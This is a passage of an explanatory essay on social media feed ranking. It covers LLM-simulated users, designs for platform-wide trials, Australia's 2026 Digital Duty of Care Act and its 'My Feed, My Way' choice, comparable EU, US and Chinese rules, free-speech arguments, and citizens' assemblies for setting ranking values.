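Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems lie in the structure of social media more than in its algorithms. People repost what moves them, reposts introduce them to new accounts, and the accounts they then follow determine what they see next. This explanation is plausible for political separation, which hardly changed under any remedy.

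The argument is less convincing for unequal attention. The starting version already gave half of each feed to popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. Removing this ranking made attention far more equal, so it was clearly part of the cause. The ranking remedies also changed only the half of the feed that came from strangers, so a stronger version might do more. The harm from chronological order is easy to exaggerate, because partisanship and popularity were only weakly linked to begin with, with correlations of about 0.1.

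The bigger question is whether simulated users behave like people. A language model told that it is a Republican who likes hunting may act out a stereotype and follow only other Republicans. Larooij and Törnberg warn about hidden biases and the difficulty of checking such models against reality. They repeated the starting version with two other language models and got similar patterns, but this would not reveal a bias that all three models share.

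Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, compared simulated users with real ones more directly. They showed nearly 14,000 simulated users feeds of 40 posts and added news to the feeds. The effect was in the same direction as in an experiment with people, and similar in size after adjusting for the amount of news added. But the simulation measured how users liked and shared posts, while the experiment with people measured how they watched videos.

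Another result is a reason for caution. Placing two news posts at random positions raised news from 1.1% to 7.6% of the simulated users' actions. Moving those posts to first and third place raised it to 40.8%. Real people also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but two news posts out of 40 seem unlikely to attract two-fifths of their likes, comments, reposts and follows. Li and colleagues didn't check this result against a human experiment. They also cite research showing that simulated people vary less than real ones and can give different results when researchers repeat a test.

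Simulations can therefore help find side effects worth testing, such as the concentration of attention under a bridging ranker, but they can't yet show how large those effects would be on a real platform.

### A trial across a whole platform

To measure how authors and networks respond, a platform would have to change the feed for whole communities instead of scattered individuals. It could divide its users into groups whose members mostly follow one another, such as people in the same region or language area, and randomly choose which groups get the new ranker. Authors whose readers are mostly in the chosen groups would then have a reason to adapt. National politicians and celebrities have readers in every group, so the trial would capture only part of their response.

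A second design could test how those authors respond to the new ranker. The platform would randomly choose some of them, tell them how the ranker works, and apply it to their posts for every reader. Researchers could then see whether these authors become less hostile or only learn to write posts that score well. Independent readers would need to judge the posts, because the ranker's own scores can't show the difference.

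By the standard formula, the trial would need about 21,500 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.027 SD if researchers compared only the answers people gave at the end. Assigning whole communities instead of individuals raises that number, because people in the same community resemble each other. With 100 survey respondents per community and a correlation of 0.01 between their answers, each group would need about 43,000 people in roughly 430 communities. Asking everyone the same questions before the trial would reduce the number needed, perhaps by a lot, because political feelings change slowly.

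A future trial should include phones and run for at least two years, since Facebook's test of quality terms had opposite effects on activity after one month and after two years. Researchers should report warmth towards each party separately, so that readers can tell whether people like their opponents more or their own side less. They should also measure retention, revenue and user experience, and keep surveying people who leave. The trial would need at least three versions of the feed: the platform's normal ranking, one that only demotes hostile posts, and one that also promotes constructive ones. Comparing them would settle whether promoting constructive posts adds anything to demoting hostile ones, which Stray and colleagues' trial left open.

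Only the platforms can run such a trial, but outside researchers can narrow down what it should test. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) recommends that companies fund independent experiments and support tools such as browser extensions and realistic mock platforms, which are expensive to build. Recruiting participants alone cost the Prosocial Ranking Challenge more than $400,000.

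## Who should set the default and choose the values

Trials that measure a ranking's effects on people can't establish who has the right to choose it. On most platforms, the company chooses both the default feed and what the ranking formula rewards. Users have a claim to a say in these choices because the results affect them, and governments have one because some of the harm reaches people who never use the platform.

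Lawmakers have mostly focused on the default. It matters a great deal because few people change it, and a government can regulate it without saying which posts are good.

### Australia's choice of feed

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). The Act requires online services to reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm. It also requires social media platforms to offer a switch that turns off algorithmic feeds and to keep it easy to find (Stan, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, 2026).

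The government calls this part of the law "My Feed, My Way". In September, the prime minister, Albanese, and the communications minister, Wells, announced in *My feed, My Way* that platforms will notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed. One option includes personalised recommendations, and the other shows the friends and creators the user follows. The platform must then respect that choice when the user opens the app.

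Many platforms already have a tab for followed accounts but return users to recommendations on the next visit. A lasting choice would end this reset, but much of the detail is still missing. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the Act gives the minister power to specify which services must offer the choice and how their controls must work. The duty of care takes effect after a 12-month transition.

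The plan also doesn't specify how a platform orders posts from followed accounts, so the feed may not be chronological, and the angry political post in the four-post example could still come first. GeekRadar adds that choosing a feed of followed accounts doesn't by itself limit what data the app collects, so it may not give users more privacy.

Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that US officials objected in September to possible "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". The plan the Australian government announced requires neither. According to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, the Greens and the campaigner Chanel Contos wanted to go further and require platforms to get a user's explicit consent before recommending anything by algorithm.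 Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out of social media* reports that the government instead said platforms would have to provide both options, and avoided calling the scheme opt-in or opt-out.

The difference matters for people who dismiss the notice, because whoever writes the rule decides which feed they get. Suppose 25% of users choose followed accounts, 35% choose recommendations and 40% close the pop-up without answering. If the platform can leave that last group's feed as it was, 75% of users will keep the recommended feed. Under an opt-in rule, the same responses would give 65% the follow-only feed.

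### Who defines harm

Australia's fiercest argument was about a different power, the minister's power to add to the list of seriously harmful material. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft released for consultation in September, would have let the minister add anything he or she was satisfied "may cause serious harm". In the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the opposition Coalition objected to giving politicians "sweeping powers over lawful speech". The government removed the power in October, before introducing the bill.

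The law changed in other ways between September and November:

| Issue | September draft | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding new kinds of harm | The minister could do it | Parliament must amend the Act |
| Material platforms need not suppress | No separate list | Includes journalism, academic research and public health material |
| Maximum penalty for breaching the duty | A$109.2 million | A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
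| Compensation | No dedicated right to sue | Individuals and groups can sue |

The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) notes that the list of material harmful to children still ends with anything else that may cause them serious harm. Platforms, the regulator and the courts will have to work out what this catch-all includes.

The higher penalty affects only large companies. GeekRadar calculates that 5% of turnover exceeds the fixed amount once a company takes in more than A$2.184 billion a year. For Meta, whose revenue was about US$165 billion in 2024, the maximum penalty would be more than US$8 billion, although a court would decide the actual amount.

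These changes didn't win over the opposition. Its leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said in September, "This is not about giving government control, it is about giving people control."

Albanese's description fits the feed choice well, because people who choose a feed of accounts they follow can still search for any other post, and people who like recommendations can keep them. It fits less well with the duty to protect people from harmful material, because a company facing a large fine has a reason to remove lawful posts it is unsure about. Someone could therefore oppose that duty and support the feed choice without contradiction.

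The duty also has a narrower purpose than many critics of engagement-based ranking would like. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) found little in the draft to suggest that the duty would cover risks to democracy or elections, which are central to the European Union's law. If the same is true of the Act, Australia will rely mainly on users' own choices to address political hostility in feeds, and a user's choice doesn't change what other people see.

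### Minors and their parents

Australia bars under-16s from holding accounts on many platforms, and feed design helps determine which ones. Under the Australian Government's *Updates to social media minimum age rules*, a platform is age-restricted only if it has recommendations based on the user's account or another listed feature, such as an endless feed or visible likes. This may encourage companies that want younger users to build services without these features.

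People over 16 can choose their feed. Those under 18 also get protection from harmful design features, but they can still choose the recommended feed themselves.

California and New York let parents decide whether under-18s can have an "addictive feed". California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both signed in 2024, bar platforms from providing one to these users without a parent's consent. California defines it as a feed that selects or prioritises posts using information about the user or the user's device. The exceptions include posts from accounts the user has asked to follow, provided the platform doesn't use other information about the user to prioritise them.

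These definitions determine which remedies from earlier sections a platform could use. Under California's law, a teenager's follow-only feed could probably put civil or accurate posts first if each post got the same score for every reader. The feed couldn't use predictions of which posts that teenager would call worth their time, because those predictions depend on past behaviour. A law aimed at engagement-based ranking can therefore also block the better signals meant to replace it.

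Australia's September draft used a still broader definition, under which a service had a "recommender feature" if it could use any information associated with a user's account to select material and display it to that user. Read literally, this covers even a chronological list of posts from followed accounts, since the platform has to look up whom the user follows. The draft used the term in its rules on design features for children. A narrower definition would have distinguished feeds based on the accounts a user chooses to follow from feeds based on profiling the user.

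New York left much of the detail to its attorney general, who published proposed rules in September 2025. The feed restrictions take effect 180 days after the rules are finalised. California's law first covered users whom a platform knows to be minors. From January 2027, it requires platforms to take reasonable steps to establish users' ages.

Courts can also change feeds by making companies pay for harm. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several US states that it had targeted young users with features designed to keep them engaged. In March 2026 a California jury found against Meta and YouTube over designs that were dangerous for young people. Such cases give companies a strong incentive to change, but companies can't tell from a payment which ranking would be acceptable.

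### Europe's feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms designated as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. The rule has applied to the first designated platforms since August 2023, and they can keep the personalised feed as the default.

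The EU option, a feed without profiling, removes predictions about the individual but can still recommend posts by strangers. TikTok said in 2023 that its European version would show popular local and global videos, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. Australia's option removes posts by strangers but may keep the predictions. A user who declines "the algorithm" could therefore see the cat clip first in Europe and the angry political post first in Australia.

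The European option has also been hard to use. Regulators have complained that platforms don't make opting out easy enough, according to Сизов (2026) in *Австралія запровадила нові правила вибору користувачів для алгоритмів соціальних мереж* ("Australia has introduced new rules on user choice for social media algorithms").

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta, and on 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram direct, simple access to a feed without profiling, and to keep them on it when they moved around or reopened the app. The court treated the automatic return to the profiled feed as a manipulative design that interfered with users' free choice. It was also concerned about access to information before the Dutch election later that month. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, and said it would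 appeal.

The ruling shows why the wording of a right to choose matters. Meta already offered a feed without profiling, but users who had to select it several times a day would soon give up. Australia's plan addresses this problem from the start by letting users choose the default.

China has required services to offer an option that doesn't target personal characteristics, or an easy way to turn recommendations off, since March 2022.

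| Place | Who is covered | Feed if nobody makes a choice | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Users over 16 | Depends on the rules and the platform | The user |
| European Union | Users of very large platforms | Usually personalised | The user |
| California and New York | Under-18s | No "addictive feed" | A parent |
| China | Users of recommendation services | Can be personalised | The user |

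Uptake in one of these places wouldn't directly predict uptake in another. A European who rejects a feed of popular videos might choose a feed of accounts they follow. Existing users also found some of the accounts they follow through earlier recommendations.

### Whether a feed is speech

American opponents of these laws argue that ordering posts is a form of speech, and that the First Amendment protects it from state control just as it protects a newspaper's choice of front page. They add that teenagers have a right to receive lawful speech, and that age checks make adults identify themselves before they can read. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised the free-speech objection in a September 2026 brief.

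States reply that they are regulating how posts are delivered. California's law doesn't remove any post or favour any opinion. A 15-year-old can still search for a video or follow its maker, and a parent can agree to the personalised feed. On this view, the law is more like a limit on product design than an order to a newspaper editor.

The US Supreme Court left both arguments open in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024. It said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards, but it expressly did not decide whether the same is true of a feed whose algorithm responds solely to how users behave. In September 2025 a federal appeals court rejected most of an industry challenge to California's law, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how that feed works. But it blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.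 Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own cases that November.

Under this distinction, a company that ranks posts by stated values has a strong claim to constitutional protection because it is plainly expressing a view about what deserves attention, while a company that only predicts clicks has a weaker claim. US states may therefore find it easier to restrict engagement-based ranking than to prescribe a replacement. A law that gave minors a feed limited to accounts they follow would probably be much easier to defend than one that ordered platforms to promote civility.

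The newspaper comparison is strongest where a company can explain its editorial choices. It is weaker for a formula like X's, which rewards replies regardless of what they say. But almost every large feed also involves some editorial judgement, because platforms demote spam, clickbait and abuse. A court would have to decide how much of this judgement is enough to make the whole feed expressive.

### More than an off switch

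Moehring and colleagues argue in *Better Feeds* that platforms could rank content by what people find valuable over the long term, so policymakers don't have to choose between today's engagement-based feeds and chronological ones. The paper recommends three ways for laws to encourage this kind of ranking.

One proposal would have platforms disclose what goes into their rankings, including the data, the weights and the metrics companies use to judge their product teams. Platforms would let users choose between feeds, including one designed for their long-term benefit, and would give minors such a feed by default. They would also keep random groups of users out of ranking changes for a year or more, and publish audited comparisons between these groups and everyone else.

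The holdouts would deal with a weakness of current practice, because a regulator that saw only a short launch test could miss a reversal like the one Facebook found after two years.

But someone must still define long-term value, and publishing the definition would let others criticise it without giving them any power to change it.

Another option is to require platforms to allow feeds from outside providers. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, calls the ability to turn off personalised recommendations "a sensible start" and points to Bluesky's marketplace of feeds, where a university could highlight research and a news organisation could favour verified reporting. This would divide control among many providers, but someone would still have to set the default.

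One expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) doubts that even a good choice of feed gives users much more agency, because friends, social norms and online communities also shape what they encounter. That is a reason to expect modest results from any ranking law, but it leaves open who should control the ranking.

### The charge of social engineering

Critics call value-based ranking social engineering, because people open an app to see friends or football and someone else uses the visit to make them more tolerant or more trusting. Most participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X didn't notice that their feeds had changed, but they had agreed to take part in a study, which ordinary users of a re-ranked platform would not have done.

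Supporters reply that engagement-based ranking also steers people. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching to the ranked feed changed users' opinions about current events, an effect nobody had voted for either. A company may not have intended such an effect at first, but keeping the formula after learning about it is a choice.

This reply refutes the claim that keeping the existing formula avoids interfering with people, but it doesn't establish that any particular company, minister or researcher is entitled to choose the replacement.

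The choice becomes harder as a value becomes more specific. Nearly everyone in a democracy agrees that parties should settle disputes without violence. But the scale that Jia and colleagues turned into a ranking rule also counts opposition to cooperation between parties as anti-democratic. A voter may have good reasons to reject a particular compromise, and demoting posts that oppose it favours one side of an ordinary political dispute.

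Letting each user pick the values avoids most of this objection, since people are then steering themselves. But those who most enjoy attacking others are unlikely to ask for fewer attacks. A platform could make a civil feed the default and let anyone leave it. That respects people who object, but everyone else loses some of the benefit. Making the civil feed mandatory protects the targets of hostility better but needs a much stronger justification.

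Governments have a particular conflict of interest because some posts criticise them. A minister who could set the weight given to "divisive" political content could bury complaints about the government, and so could the next minister from another party. Public broadcasters offer a partial model. The law gives them a broad mission, but editors who don't answer to ministers day to day choose the lead story.

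### Choosing values in public

Aviv Ovadya, who proposed bridging-based ranking, has argued that platforms should hand some contested decisions to citizens' assemblies, because neither chief executives nor politicians have enough legitimacy to make them alone. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery to resemble the population. Its members hear evidence, question experts, deliberate and make recommendations.

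Platforms have tried public participation, though mostly on questions other than ranking. Facebook once let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30% took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 669,000 of roughly a billion users voted. About 88% of voters opposed the changes, which included ending the voting system. Facebook made the changes anyway because turnout, at less than 0.1%, was below the threshold.

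Choosing participants by lottery avoids the turnout problem, because it needs hundreds of willing people instead of hundreds of millions. In late 2022 Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to deliberate online about bullying in virtual reality. The event showed that a company can consult a large, varied group on a difficult subject, but Meta chose the subject and kept the final decision.

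Small assemblies can leave out minority groups entirely. If organisers drew 40 members at random, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have no members about one time in eight. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but then they have to decide which groups get them.

People could also vote on the weights directly. Suppose five voters choose how much a bridging score should count in the four-post feed, using the max-min scores from earlier, and they ask for weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10. The table shows each post's engagement score plus its weighted bridging score.

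| Post | Median weight (1) | Average weight (2.7) |
|---|---|---|
| A: friend's photo | 1.10 | 2.29 |
| B: angry political post | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| C: local newspaper's explainer | 0.66 | 1.51 |
| D: cat clip | 1.10 | 2.38 |

The same five votes put the angry post first with the median and last with the average, so the method of counting needs as much public agreement as the values do. The average also rewards exaggeration. If the last voter asked for 100 instead of 10, the average would rise to 20.7 while the median stayed at 1.

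Few voters could predict how a ranking weight of 2.7 would change their feed, so an assembly would do better to set aims and limits than exact weights. It could, for example, ask for fewer insults without demoting one party's posts more than another's for the same behaviour. Engineers could then look for weights that meet those aims, and outside auditors could report whether the weights do so. The food donation service described earlier went further by letting the people affected help write the formula, but they shared a practical task, while a national feed has to serve people who disagree about what it is for.

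On a global platform, an assembly in Australia has no obvious authority over what Canadians see, yet posts and arguments cross between the two countries. Separate weights for each country would respect each public's decision, but they would also let a government that controls its assembly claim popular support for censorship.

### Facts and principles in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Australia could learn how much its notice influences people by having platforms randomise the order and wording of the options. By the standard sample-size formula, a test would need about 7,500 people per version to detect a difference between 25% and 27% choosing followed accounts. Asking the same people again after six months would show whether they liked the feed they chose or had just tapped the nearest button.

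Researchers may be able to check whether platforms keep their commitments. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists schemes for access to platform data and "sock puppet identities", or invented accounts, among the bill's provisions. Researchers could use such accounts to select the follow-only feed, return each day and record what appeared.

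Evidence could also test the censorship warning. The critics will have a strong case if platforms start removing far more lawful political posts in Australia than in similar countries once the duty takes effect. Giving two assemblies the same evidence and having them deliberate separately could test whether public processes give stable answers. If one wanted much more civility and the other much less, it would be hard to call either result the public's considered view.

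These tests would not settle other disagreements. Lawmakers can use a study to learn how much sleep a 16-year-old loses to a recommended feed, but not to establish whether the decision belongs to the teenager or a parent. Measuring how much a civil feed reduces hostility doesn't determine how far a platform may change what one adult reads for the benefit of others. An experiment also can't establish whether a company's ranking deserves the protection given to a newspaper's front page. Those answers depend on what people think they owe one another and whom they trust to decide when they disagree.
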